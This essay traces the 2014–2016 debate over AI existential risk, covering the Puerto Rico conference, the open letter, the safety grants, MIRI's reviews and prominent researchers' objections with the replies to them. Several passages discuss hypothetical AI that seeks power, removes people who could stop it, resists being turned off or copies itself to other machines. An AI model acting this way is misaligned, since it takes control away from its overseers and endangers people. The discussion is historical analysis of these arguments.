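Formal publication made some arguments clearer. Chalmers had numbered his premises, so readers could see that four of the seven wholehearted skeptics had not really attacked any of them. But Hanson and Yudkowsky had already taken the question of diminishing returns, which Chalmers considered crucial, further on their blog in 2008 than his commentators did. LessWrong also produced good criticism. In a long discussion there, *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, Vladimir Nesov objected that people too often presented the intelligence explosion as the reason to work on Friendly AI, when it was a separate question of strategy. Muehlhauser relied on much the same distinction in his July 2012 reply to Karnofsky.

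Blogs were also far quicker. Yudkowsky answered Karnofsky in about a month, while Chalmers's exchange took three years from the Summit talk to the published reply. Muehlhauser tried to get the benefits of both by posting his chapter on LessWrong during peer review, as *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'*, so readers there could suggest changes before the book came out.

Readers were less likely to see Hanson's response. The person who later copied it to LessWrong had first tried linking to it, but people tended not to realize they had to scroll past the whole chapter to find it.

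## What did the 2015 Puerto Rico conference and its grants change?

In late 2014, Max Tegmark phoned large numbers of AI researchers about a conference in Puerto Rico, hoping that if enough well-known people agreed to come, others would follow. He wanted researchers who would never have applied to attend MIRI's research workshops, as most participants there had. In *Life 3.0* (2017), Tegmark explained that he wanted everyone to stop "bickering about how worried to be" and agree on research that could start right away.

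### Who came, and under what rules

The conference ran from 2 to 5 January 2015 at a hotel in San Juan, with support from Jaan Tallinn, FLI and CSER. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists a planning committee of eleven, nine of whom worked in AI. They included DeepMind's three founders, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, and Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman. Horvitz and Selman's AAAI panel had met without the risk organizations, but now they helped plan a meeting between AI researchers and Yudkowsky and Bostrom.

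Only one of the five half-day sessions was about an intelligence explosion. The other four covered an overview, the economy, the law, and how and when people might create human-level AI. The organizers asked speakers on human-level AI to leave machine goals and ethics for later in the day. After lunch, attendees had more than two hours for discussions on the beach.

FLI invited no reporters and imposed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may not reveal who said what. Tegmark attributed these restrictions to an event at MIT a few months earlier. Elon Musk had talked about space there for an hour and then taken a student's question about AI, and most news outlets reported little except his remark that "we are summoning the demon".

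*Popular Science* reported that about 70 researchers attended. The participant list, the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), has 77 names, including lawyers, economists and investors. Several people on it, including Robin Hanson and Bill Hibbard, had disagreed with the risk organizations. Selman, Tom Dietterich and Margaret Boden had served on the skeptical AAAI panel, though Boden was by then an adviser to CSER.

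The list doesn't include Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, the roboticist Rodney Brooks or Ben Goertzel. Horvitz and Peter Norvig are also missing, although both were on the committee. The list doesn't show whether these people declined or were never invited. FLI had gathered skeptics who were willing to spend a long weekend on the subject, and some of the absent researchers went on dismissing it in public.

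The organizers also, oddly, put Hanson on the panel about jobs and the economy rather than the one about an intelligence explosion. By Tegmark's account, the people on stage at the end of the intelligence explosion session were Yudkowsky, Musk, Bostrom, Selman, Shane Legg, Murray Shanahan, Vernor Vinge and FLI's Richard Mallah. Selman seems to have been the main skeptic.

### What participants said afterwards

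Tegmark described "remarkable consensus" that the world needed more research on AI safety. He thought many researchers became comfortable with the topic once they saw how many of their peers were interested. Selman emailed him to say he had never been to a better organized or more exciting scientific meeting.

Andrew McAfee, who studies technology and the economy at MIT, arrived at the conference without much concern about AI safety and had written about why. In a *Financial Times* post excerpted in Afflictor's *I Kept Hearing Variations Of ‘Quicker Than We Thought’*, he said he had changed his mind "maybe a little bit." He found it fairly persuasive that people should be concerned about any possible threat to humanity's existence, even a distant and vague one. But he still thought AI would need several more discoveries as big as the structure of DNA before it was worth worrying about.

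McAfee was struck when people building AI for Atari games, Go, self-driving cars, speech and towel folding told him that progress had beaten their original forecasts and then their revised ones. He could have heard this at an ordinary technical conference, and it may have unsettled him as much as any argument about risk.

Because of the Chatham House Rule, outsiders cannot check which objections came up in San Juan or how well anyone answered them. By contrast, the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky can be read in full. The rule may well have let researchers speak more freely, but it also meant that the fullest account came from Tegmark, who had organized the event.

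### What the open letter asked for

Participants passed around an open letter, and Tegmark says almost all of them signed it. It became public on 11 January. Most of the text, which CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reproduces, is about AI's successes and possible benefits. The letter says that AI researchers have made great progress on speech, images and self-driving cars, that companies will pay large sums for small improvements, and that the end of disease and poverty is "not unfathomable". The nearest thing to a warning is a phrase about "avoiding potential pitfalls".

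The signatories recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", and said that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter does not mention extinction, superintelligence or an intelligence explosion, which come up only in the longer list of research priorities that accompanied it. The list is carefully worded. Someone who thought *Superintelligence* was entirely wrong could still agree that research on an intelligence explosion "has been highlighted by past and current projects" as potentially useful for keeping control of AI in the long term.

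This breadth brought in people who would not have signed anything stronger. The Future of Life Institute lists LeCun and Bengio among the signatories, although neither had been in San Juan, and Tegmark counted more than 8,000 signatures. He thought it had become harder to dismiss people worried about AI safety as ignorant, because they now included many of the field's leaders. Open Philanthropy understood that an official at the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American computer science, contacted Stuart Russell partly because of the letter. Russell then pressed for language similar to the letter's in one of the foundation's calls for proposals.

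The signatories did not agree on what they had signed. Selman, who had worked on both the letter and the list of priorities, told Popular Science (*An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence*, 2015) that the letter was meant to calm the public and draw attention to nearer problems, such as a mortgage company's software digging into an applicant's private data. He said of AI taking over that "it's not that big of a worry for us", and he thought a few people could study it as a theoretical question. McAfee seems to have read the letter as a statement about distant dangers. He said he had not signed it, at least not yet, because he doubted those dangers.

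Selman also doubted that an AI could suddenly make itself far more capable. He thought newcomers confused what is possible in principle with what is possible in practice. For many problems in computer science, the work grows exponentially with the number of variables, so even an enormous increase in computing power lets a machine solve only slightly larger ones. He suspected there might be fundamental barriers to computers becoming great programmers or mathematicians. AI has since become very good at both, but his point about scaling still bears on how fast an AI could improve itself.

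Open Philanthropy paused its inquiry into the experts' silence to attend the conference, and reports of the event helped change Holden Karnofsky's mind. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Open Philanthropy's staff admitted that they didn't know how many signatories meant to support research on losing control of AI. They argued that the signatures were a reason for concern either way, because experts either took the problem seriously or had signed without comment, which suggested that people who should have been examining the question were not doing so.

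This reasoning leaves out people like Selman, who had examined the question, thought the danger was remote, and signed because he wanted the other research. His signature is evidence for neither conclusion. Broad wording was a good way to recruit researchers, who can work on the same problem for different reasons. But the letter was almost useless as a measure of what those researchers believed about Bostrom's argument, though its supporters were sometimes tempted to use it that way.

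FLI got a better measure two years later, at its follow-up conference in Asilomar, California, which LeCun, Ng and Bengio attended. The organizers surveyed attendees on a list of principles and kept only those that at least 90% supported. One was that people must plan for "catastrophic or existential risks" from AI, and another was that AI designed to improve itself recursively must be under strict controls. This language was much closer to the risk organizations' own than anything in the 2015 letter. But attendees also endorsed a statement that there was no consensus on how capable AI could become, and a person could support strict controls on self-improving AI without expecting anyone to build it.

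### The secrecy and the headlines

Keeping journalists out of the conference did little to improve their coverage of it. One headline announced that Musk and Stephen Hawking had signed the letter "in Hopes of Preventing Robot Uprising". Wired's report, *AI Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World's Brightest Minds* (McMillan, 2015), opened with Musk on stage at the closed-door meeting, discussing an intelligence explosion. Volunteers also had to remove fake signatures from the letter, including "Skynet" and "HAL 9000".

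*Popular Science* called the conference "a genuinely secretive event" and noted that the organizers still would not release a full list of attendees. But it directed most of its anger at other journalists. CNET and the BBC had quoted nobody who worked on the letter and had used old remarks by Musk and Hawking instead. FLI had not made reporting easy, since journalists didn't know whom to call. Still, the magazine reached Selman and FLI's Viktoriya Krakovna, who was alarmed that the coverage was almost all about superintelligence.

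The magazine's writer had presented FLI as mildly curious about runaway AI and in no hurry. On 15 January Musk announced that he was giving $10 million and talked about outcomes from which civilization might not recover. The writer then added a note to the article saying that he had underplayed FLI's interest in acting on superintelligence right away. Tegmark later quoted the article as his favorite piece of coverage, without mentioning the note. The article is the best evidence that the letter's wording hid this interest, because the writer was misled even though he had read the letter carefully and interviewed the people behind it.

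Some supporters of the project made the subject sound even milder. A skeptic could agree with nearly all of a post from CRASSH, a humanities centre at Cambridge, which discussed self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and the 2010 stock market crash, and said that human-level AI was "luckily" still decades or possibly centuries away.

### Musk's money and who applied for it

Musk almost didn't fund the safety research program. On 27 December, he told Tegmark by phone that he didn't think it would work. He was afraid it would create a false sense of security, letting reckless researchers carry on while only claiming to care about safety. Tegmark argued that the program would make AI safety respectable and get more AI researchers working on it. After the call, Musk emailed to offer $5 million over three years and wondered about making it $10 million.

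FLI planned to give out about $6 million of this in an open competition. It received nearly 300 applications for a total of about $100 million, and a panel of AI professors and other researchers chose 37, or about one in eight. The awards came to about $7 million, according to *And the winners are…* (Tegmark, 2015).

Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 to the Future of Life Institute's grant competition after deciding that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. Its *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) described the competition as the first set of grants explicitly meant for mainstream academic work on AI safety. Open Philanthropy also had some influence over the results through Dario Amodei, who joined the review panel and pushed for eleven proposals to reach the second round. Ten of them did, and four of those won grants.

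The competition put off some of the people FLI most needed. FLI told finalists that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance, and universities could take no more than 15% for overheads. For an established laboratory, the money may not have been worth the paperwork. Some proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds, including ones Open Philanthropy considered strong, and it thought the small budgets might have been part of the reason. It also noticed that the winning proposals included rather little work on deep learning, the method behind most of the progress that had surprised McAfee.

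The funders and applicants knew each other well. Daniel Dewey, who helped run the competition, was a friend and former colleague of Nick Beckstead, who took part in Open Philanthropy's decision. MIRI submitted two proposals. Muehlhauser had left MIRI to work for GiveWell, and Nate Soares, his successor at MIRI, shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this. These ties were probably hard to avoid in such a small field, but they meant that being an insider could help an applicant even if nobody intended it to.

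### Which recipients were new to the subject

Several grant winners already took AI risk seriously. Benja Fallenstein worked at MIRI, Russell was advising CSER, and Paul Christiano and Owain Evans had been interested enough to attend the San Juan conference. By Open Philanthropy's count, eight of the 37 grants went to people or groups in effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible. Open Philanthropy thought these recipients would probably have done similar work anyway.

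Other recipients came from the mainstream of the field. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon won a grant to make AI systems explain their decisions, and Stefano Ermon of Stanford worked on systems that know how uncertain they are. Dietterich, then president of AAAI, received money for AI that notices when it is in an unfamiliar situation. Among the recipients Open Philanthropy named, he is probably the closest to a former doubter, but only because he had belonged to the AAAI panel. The panel had favored this kind of research, so he didn't have to change his mind to accept the grant.

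Many of these people were still involved two years later. Veloso, Ermon, Dietterich, Christiano and Evans went to the Asilomar conference in January 2017, as did Heather Roff, who had a grant to study human control of autonomous weapons. This is weak evidence of lasting interest, because FLI held a workshop for its grant winners just before the conference and most of the grants had not yet run out. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi joked there that the meetings had become boring, which showed that safety research was now a real field.

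Russell did the most to build a permanent institution. In 2016 he launched the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, with colleagues from Cornell and the University of Michigan. FLI helped fund it, and Open Philanthropy gave it $5.5 million, Open Philanthropy's largest grant in the field at the time, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. Jacob Steinhardt, who had argued with Yudkowsky in 2013, used FLI's support to hold a workshop at a major machine learning conference in 2016. Russell and Steinhardt had both been interested in the problem before the San Juan conference, and the money let them bring in other people.

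Tegmark also counted OpenAI, which Musk and others launched as a nonprofit later in 2015, among the signs that safety research was "here to stay". OpenAI hired safety researchers, but it also became a leading developer of the technology that Musk had called a demon, so people who fear a race to build powerful AI may see its founding as a setback. Tegmark's account does not show that the conference led to OpenAI's founding.

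### How Open Philanthropy judged the grants

After a year and a half, recipients had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and had organized or taken part in 87 workshops. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) gives these figures, which came from FLI, along with its own impressions:

| Projects | Open Philanthropy's view |
|---|---|
| 4 | Particularly likely to help the field grow |
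| 9 | Promising, and unlikely to have happened without the competition |
| 6 on policy and strategy | At least some would probably have happened anyway |
| 8 within effective altruism | Similar work somewhat likely anyway |
| 2 on rationality training | Likely to be valuable |

By this estimate, the competition was probably responsible for at least nine promising projects that nobody else would have funded, which is a decent return on $7 million. But the estimate rests mostly on the judgments of Dewey, who had helped run the competition and said he had not looked at the projects in depth. FLI's staff also reviewed the text before publication. Many of the projects received about $60,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy said was less than it would expect one graduate student to cost.

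It had also become more worried that academics might relabel their existing research as AI safety and carry on with it. Musk had feared a more serious version of this in December 2014. Relabeling would inflate the count of papers and workshops without giving the researchers any reason to reconsider the risk.

### Paying MIRI despite the reviews

Open Philanthropy put more effort into evaluating MIRI than into evaluating any of FLI's grant winners. In 2016 it asked MIRI for five of its best recent results. Four of them dealt with assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. Eight outside academics and four advisers, including Amodei, Steinhardt and Christiano, reviewed the papers. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand why the research mattered.

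The reviewers mostly found the work difficult but unimpressive. The exception was one paper that its reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. They also largely agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. MIRI had predicted that, without time for much more discussion, the reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not its work was any good. That may have been true, but it meant that a bad review could not count against MIRI.

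Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, after deciding against $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. The grant was still the largest MIRI had received (MIRI, 2016). Open Philanthropy thought its assessment might be wrong, and noted that Christiano was the most optimistic of its advisers and had thought about the subject the longest. It also wanted some researchers to concentrate on how the usual methods could fail. Its advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI deserved something for having described the value alignment problem in detail as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else was interested.

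Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic" communication had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of AI risk, or afraid that working on it would associate them with MIRI. It gave no names or examples, but the complaint is more credible from a funder that wanted MIRI to succeed than it would be from a rival.

A year later the grant rose to $3.75 million over three years, about half of MIRI's budget. Most of the advisers were still unconvinced, and Open Philanthropy (2017) said the balance of their opinions still left it skeptical. But since the first grant, one machine learning researcher, whom the field considered outstanding, had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method for assigning those probabilities. Open Philanthropy had also made several other grants by then, so a large one to MIRI would look less like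 an endorsement of MIRI's approach.

One enthusiastic reviewer is weak justification for so much money, especially since a funder that keeps asking experts will probably find one eventually. But Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether MIRI's research had a reasonable chance of being extremely valuable, not whether MIRI was probably right. For that purpose, one well-qualified believer matters more than several uninterested skeptics.

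### Why more money doesn't mean more believers

Spending on AI safety roughly doubled in 2015 and doubled again in 2016. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates it at $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. In 2014, MIRI and FHI accounted for almost all of the spending. In 2016, more than 50 organizations had some explicit AI safety program. The figures are rough, particularly for companies, and leave out mainstream research on checking and controlling software.

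Some of the growth came from researchers changing employers. Several key researchers moved from MIRI and FHI to Google DeepMind and OpenAI, where the estimate puts their cost at about $300,000 a year each. A researcher who leaves a poorly funded nonprofit for OpenAI can add roughly ten times as much to the total as before, without any change in their views.

The FLI grants explain much of the rest. If recipients spent nothing in 2015 and 37% of their money in 2016, as the estimate assumes, the grants account for about $2.6 million of that year's $3.3 million increase. Applying for a grant shows that a researcher is willing to work on a topic, and this competition also covered economics, law and weapons. The money reflects the views of its donor, Musk, who was recommending Bostrom's book on Twitter five months before he went to Puerto Rico.

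## How were the best-known AI researchers' objections answered from 2014 to 2016?

Musk's enthusiasm for *Superintelligence* brought Bostrom a much larger audience and more prominent opponents. In October 2014 Musk called AI humanity's biggest existential threat. Late that year Stephen Hawking said that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", a remark quoted in CIO's *Will A.I. drive the human race off a cliff* (2015). Famous AI researchers had mostly been able to ignore the subject, but now that it was in the news, several of them said publicly that the danger was remote or imaginary.

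One of the first big arguments took place on Edge, a website where scientists and writers comment on each other's essays. Responding to news reports about Musk and Hawking, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) argued in *The Myth Of AI* that the mythology around AI did more harm than the technology. He said that translation software, for example, relied on millions of human translators who received no money for their examples, and that people overlooked this when they imagined the software as an intelligent being. He also thought a small killer drone would be equally dangerous whether teenagers or an algorithm controlled it, so people should worry about the drone. Commenters included Rodney Brooks, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell.

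MIRI answered Lanier's point about drones in a footnote, saying that people rule the planet because of their intelligence, not their bodies. That reply is fair if the algorithm is much more intelligent than the teenagers, but it doesn't affect his complaint about the translators, which had little to do with MIRI.

The press treated the debate as a fight between celebrities. Motherboard set Brooks against Musk and Hawking and called his essay an "internet suplex", after the wrestling throw. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) complained that most readers probably learned only that "Stephen Hawking thinks AI is scary!" and then agreed or disagreed based on how they felt about the word "AI". It also noted that most researchers were hearing the arguments secondhand.

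### Ng and whether it was too early

Andrew Ng, the chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, compared worrying about superintelligent AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. By December 2015 his example was the difficulty of traveling to the star system Alpha Centauri, according to *The AI Wars* (Conn, 2015), a report from a symposium at a major machine learning conference. Ng and Yann LeCun, the head of AI research at Facebook, both thought progress might soon stall for years or decades, and neither wanted to spend time on AGI.

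The usual reply was that the case for safety research did not depend on AGI being close. MIRI said Bostrom and its own director expected AGI later than the most cited AI researchers did. In a 2013 survey, those researchers' median answers gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. Bostrom thought these numbers put too little probability on later dates. He and MIRI wanted to start early because they expected the safety work to take decades. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) compared starting early to preparing for climate change.

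MIRI argued that if, for example, people could build AGI in 200 years but needed 250 years to build it safely, knowing that AGI was 200 years away would be little comfort. It also quoted the computer scientist Kathleen Fisher, who said that security usually lags behind new technology because nobody studies how to secure something until it exists, and because security costs money without adding features.

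This shows that a distant danger can still be urgent, but Ng could have made a better objection. Early work helps only if researchers can make progress before they know what AGI will look like, and Fisher's remark suggests that they usually don't. Pei Wang had told Luke Muehlhauser much the same thing in 2012. In June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* probably gave the best answer to this objection by describing problems that researchers could study in existing systems.

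Ng was also less hostile than his comparisons suggest. At the symposium he said he was glad that other people were studying the ethics of AI, and called it "a great thing to do". MIRI was asking for a few more talented people because only a handful were working on the problem, and it did not need Ng to join them. Shane Legg of DeepMind, who spoke on the same panel, called AI safety "both overblown and underemphasized" and thought it was better to prepare before anyone needed the answers.

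### LeCun, Pinker and the desire for power

LeCun told the symposium that AI would not have "the drives that make humans do bad things to each other". He attributed these drives to evolution and could think of no reason to build an instinct for self-preservation into a machine. Pinker had made a similar argument on Edge a year earlier, accusing people who feared AI of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He wrote that being smart is not the same as wanting something, and he found it telling that so few of them imagined AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate anyone.

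MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) began its reply by accepting Pinker's distinction, which is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. MIRI worried that power would help an AI achieve almost any goal, not that the AI would enjoy power. An AI that wanted only to calculate digits of pi could calculate more of them by turning everything available into computers, and it would have a reason to get rid of people who might stop it.

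Later that month, Russell made the same case more briefly in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), his contribution to the Edge discussion. He said the concern was a machine's ability to make high-quality decisions, "not spooky emergent consciousness", and that the quality of those decisions depends on a goal people have specified.

Russell also explained why a slightly wrong goal could have very bad results. Suppose a system can control n variables, but its goal depends on only k of them, where k is smaller than n. The system will often push the other variables to extreme values if this helps even slightly with the ones in the goal. For example, a self-driving taxi whose only goal is a short journey will sacrifice the passenger's comfort and pedestrians' safety to save a few seconds. Russell compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

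These replies answered LeCun's and Pinker's objection as they had stated it, because a machine doesn't need an instinct for self-preservation if staying on helps it do its job. The replies did not show that real AI systems would pursue goals so relentlessly. MIRI's claim that taking over the world is a good idea for "almost any goal function" assumes an AI that plans far ahead and evaluates every possible way to achieve its goal slightly better. A taxi program that chooses only among routes will never evaluate a plan to take over anything. MIRI anticipated questions about AI with more limited goals, but referred readers to a chapter of Bostrom's book.

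LeCun was not persuaded. The introduction to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) still cites him as its example of an expert who puts the chance of catastrophe at effectively zero.

### Brooks and the limits of existing AI

Brooks co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and used the Roomba as evidence in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). He thought it might have more intention than any other robot, because it cleans on its own schedule and circles a dirty spot until the dirt is gone. But it doesn't know that people exist, and treats a person like any other obstacle. Deep learning could label a picture of a cat, but Brooks said it could not give a machine the knowledge that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders, or any goals of its own.

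Brooks argued that a malevolent AI would need goals, an understanding of people and the means to outmaneuver them, and he expected these to take centuries to develop. He pointed out that people had been flying planes for more than 100 years before anyone made one land on a branch, which birds do constantly, and that faster computers alone had not solved the problem. He thought that, with great luck, people might have AI with "the intentionality of a lizard" within 30 years.

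Brooks also cited a report by Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Kaj Sotala, which MIRI had published. They had studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and found that experts did no better than anyone else. Most of the predictions were wrong, and a suspicious number put the date 15 to 25 years away. Brooks concluded that nobody knew when human-level AI would arrive.

Sotala replied in a comment on Brooks's post. He found it curious that Brooks said everyone was just guessing and then, in the next paragraph, was confident that human-level AI was too far away to worry about. He thought the report gave people reason to doubt confident predictions in both directions. MIRI added that a well-informed person in 1850 had good reason to doubt that anyone would soon build a flying machine, but no good reason to be sure it would take centuries.

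Sotala had found a real contradiction, but Brooks was also pessimistic because he knew from experience how hard it was to make robots understand anything. MIRI mostly passed over this, and joked that nobody was asking whether "a conspiracy of roombas and chatterbots" could take over the world. Brooks had described the Roomba to show how far AI had to go, not to accuse anyone of asking that. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, Brundage (2015) made the reply more fairly, arguing that opinion pieces about the limits of current AI missed the book's main point.

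Some of MIRI's own readers agreed with Brooks. One, in the LessWrong discussion *Rodney Brooks talks about Evil AI and mentions MIRI*, called him a little glib but agreed with most of what he said and thought safety research was "probably mostly premature".

Brooks's forecast has held up poorly. Language models can explain at length why a cat is more like a dog than a salamander, and people already use them as agents. His view of robots has held up better, since they still have difficulty handling unfamiliar objects.

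MIRI had a stronger answer to his claim that a dangerous AI would have to be malevolent. The philosopher John Searle had made this claim more explicitly in a review of *Superintelligence*, arguing that computers have no consciousness and so no real motives. MIRI replied with the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. If losing to Deep Blue meant death, its opponent would care how well it played, not whether it was conscious of playing. Searle had not mentioned Bostrom's statement in the book that his definition of superintelligence left open whether it would be conscious.

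MIRI also gave a real example of software causing harm without malice. In 2012, faulty trading software at Knight Capital made millions of trades in 45 minutes and lost the firm $440 million. The example shows that software can do a lot of damage by doing things its programmers never intended, though it doesn't show that software would resist being stopped.

### Davis and whether AI could learn decency

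Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had read Bostrom more carefully than most other critics. He discussed his review, *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, with Muehlhauser before releasing it in October 2014. He liked the first three chapters of *Superintelligence* but disputed most of the rest.

Davis objected that Bostrom treated intelligence as a single quantity and assumed that more of it would bring much more power. A superintelligence might be to people what an elephant is to a mouse, with a far bigger brain but no control over the mouse's affairs. Davis also thought that speed mattered less than Bostrom believed, because a computer can do everything that one ten times as fast can do, given ten times as long.

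Another objection was that ethics should be one of the easier problems in AI. Bostrom thought an AI would be able to manipulate people, and Davis argued that it could hardly do so without understanding what they considered right and wrong. He saw no great technical difficulty in then getting it to follow the morality it understood. He suggested three steps:

1. Choose a collection of admirable people who are now dead, so that the AI can't manipulate their opinions.
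2. Let the AI learn about them from their biographies.
3. Tell it not to do anything that most of them would have seriously disapproved of.

Davis meant this only as a minimum standard that would keep an AI from exterminating or enslaving anybody. He also wanted every AI to have an off switch, perhaps a hidden device that would cut the power or set off a small grenade.

MIRI replied on 6 February 2015 in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, calling Davis's review one of the more substantive critiques it had seen. It complained that Davis had exaggerated Bostrom's claims, for example by saying that Bostrom expected AI to be almost omnipotent. *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence*, whose author had little connection with MIRI or FHI, said that Davis had not significantly misrepresented the book.

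MIRI's argument about speed was much stronger than its critics'. A scientist who thought a million times faster than a person could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and about 2,700 years in a day. Slower scientists could eventually reach the same results, but far too late. MIRI admitted that this advantage would shrink if the research required slow physical work, such as building a particle accelerator.

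It also argued that an intelligence explosion doesn't require a single quantity called intelligence. It might be enough for AI to be good at programming, if better programming improved its other abilities. Russell later gave a shorter answer to a similar argument by the technology writer Kevin Kelly. People may do worse than chimpanzees on some memory tests, but that is "cold comfort to the chimpanzees", he wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*.

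On ethics, MIRI mainly repeated Muehlhauser's reply to Bill Hibbard, that a machine could understand human values without caring about them. It added that if programmers tried to write Davis's rule before the AI was intelligent, they would have to define terms like "Gandhi" and "preference" in code, and would probably get them wrong. If they instead waited until the AI was superintelligent, they would already need to know that it would follow the rule honestly.

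This leaves out a third possibility, which is roughly what happened. Language models learned ordinary morality from human writing while they were still weak enough for people to test and correct, so a developer can now give one something close to Davis's instruction in plain English. Davis was right that understanding ethics would be one of the easier problems. But he was too confident about getting a model to act on that understanding, because developers can't be sure that a model trained to do so will do it in new situations.

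MIRI mentioned off switches only in passing. Destroying one machine with a grenade may not be enough, because software can run on more than one. Davis himself thought that something could always go wrong, and he had no objection to rules that would halt AI research far short of human intelligence, which was more drastic than anything MIRI was asking for.

### Armstrong's myths

By mid-2015, people worried about AI were answering the same objections so often that some of them made lists of these objections. Armstrong posted nine "myths", plus two more, after reading misleading articles that quoted him. He denied that anyone was certain of doom, that the danger involved Terminator robots, that AI had to be evil to be dangerous, and that he and his colleagues wanted to stop AI research. The Future of Life Institute published a similar list, which used a heat-seeking missile as an example of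 a machine that has a goal without being conscious.

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher who had published a paper against MIRI's view of AI motivation, went through the eleven points on Armstrong's list. He accepted one as accurate and called five at least partly straw men. He said that journalists used pictures of the Terminator to attract readers, so denying that Terminators were involved did not answer any serious critic.

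His best point was about certainty. Armstrong had written that "we're just claiming" the probability of disaster was too high to ignore. But Steve Omohundro, whose paper people at MIRI and FHI often cited, had written that without special precautions an AI "will resist being turned off" and will try to copy itself onto other machines, not that it might. If supporters wanted readers to believe they held the more modest view, they needed to stop relying on the bolder one.

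Loosemore was also wrong about predictions of when AI would arrive. Armstrong had said that anyone who is sure AI will take countless decades is making a very specific prediction, and Loosemore replied that only a tiny minority had said anything like that. But Brooks, one of the best-known roboticists in the world, had predicted a few months earlier that it would take centuries.

A list of myths is suited to answering the most common objections, which are rarely the best ones. Loosemore also complained that nobody at MIRI or FHI had ever addressed his paper, and that MIRI had refused an invitation to respond when he presented it. MIRI's reply to Davis did mention a blog post answering a similar argument by Loosemore, but MIRI had given long public replies to Brooks and Davis, who were both far more famous.

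### The debate in Washington

On 30 June 2015 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington that promotes new technology, held a debate on whether superintelligent computers were a threat. The speakers were Russell, Nate Soares of MIRI, Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon, Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech and ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson. Krakovna (2015), in *ITIF panel on superintelligence with Russell and Soares*, noted that Russell was on FLI's board and that he and Veloso had both received FLI grants.

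Atkinson was the most hostile. He wanted to double or triple AI research because it would cure diseases and relieve poverty, and he supported money for safety. But he told the others that their previous statements suggested "we could all die", according to InsideSources, and said that such talk could dry up research funding. Soares answered that even a 5% chance of AI wiping out the human race would be "a huge frickin' deal". He was asking for more work on giving machines the right goals, and told the audience that the message was not "Stop doing AI", as reported in FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?*

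Russell gave a good reply to people who thought AGI was too far away to matter. He said that AI researchers were all working toward it, that they would drive the human race off a cliff if they succeeded, and that they were apparently hoping to "run out of gas" first.

Veloso doubted that anyone would combine abilities such as language and planning in one machine, a forecast that proved wrong within a decade. She thought robots might play soccer very well by 2050 and still be unable to scramble eggs. She also compared AI to texting, which is dangerous for drivers but which nobody proposes to remove from phones. Her analogy fits misuse better than loss of control, because a phone doesn't write the messages. Arkin was less interested in dates. He called AI researchers "an arrogant crew" and thought they needed help from people outside the field.

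The speakers agreed more than the title of the event suggested. Their estimates of when superhuman AI might arrive ranged from 5 to 150 years, but they generally supported research to make machines do what their designers intended, according to ITIF's *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015). Its summary ended with a joke about the heroine of the *Terminator* films, although Soares had just told the audience how hard it was for him to appear in a news article without two pictures of the Terminator.

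The debate didn't change the host's mind. In January 2016, after a public vote, ITIF gave its annual Luddite Award to the "loose coalition of scientists and luminaries" who had raised alarms about AI in 2015. Atkinson's fear about funding was reasonable in 2015 but turned out to be wrong. The people raising the alarm were also helping to pay for AI research. Musk and others launched OpenAI in December 2015 with pledges of $1 billion, and investment in AI has grown enormously since.

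### Etzioni's survey

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle and had sat on the skeptical AAAI panel in 2009, tried to settle the matter with a survey. In 2016 he asked AAAI's fellows, a group of eminent AI researchers, when they thought people would achieve superintelligence. He gave them Bostrom's definition, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 responses, a response rate of 41%.

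| Answer | Share | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

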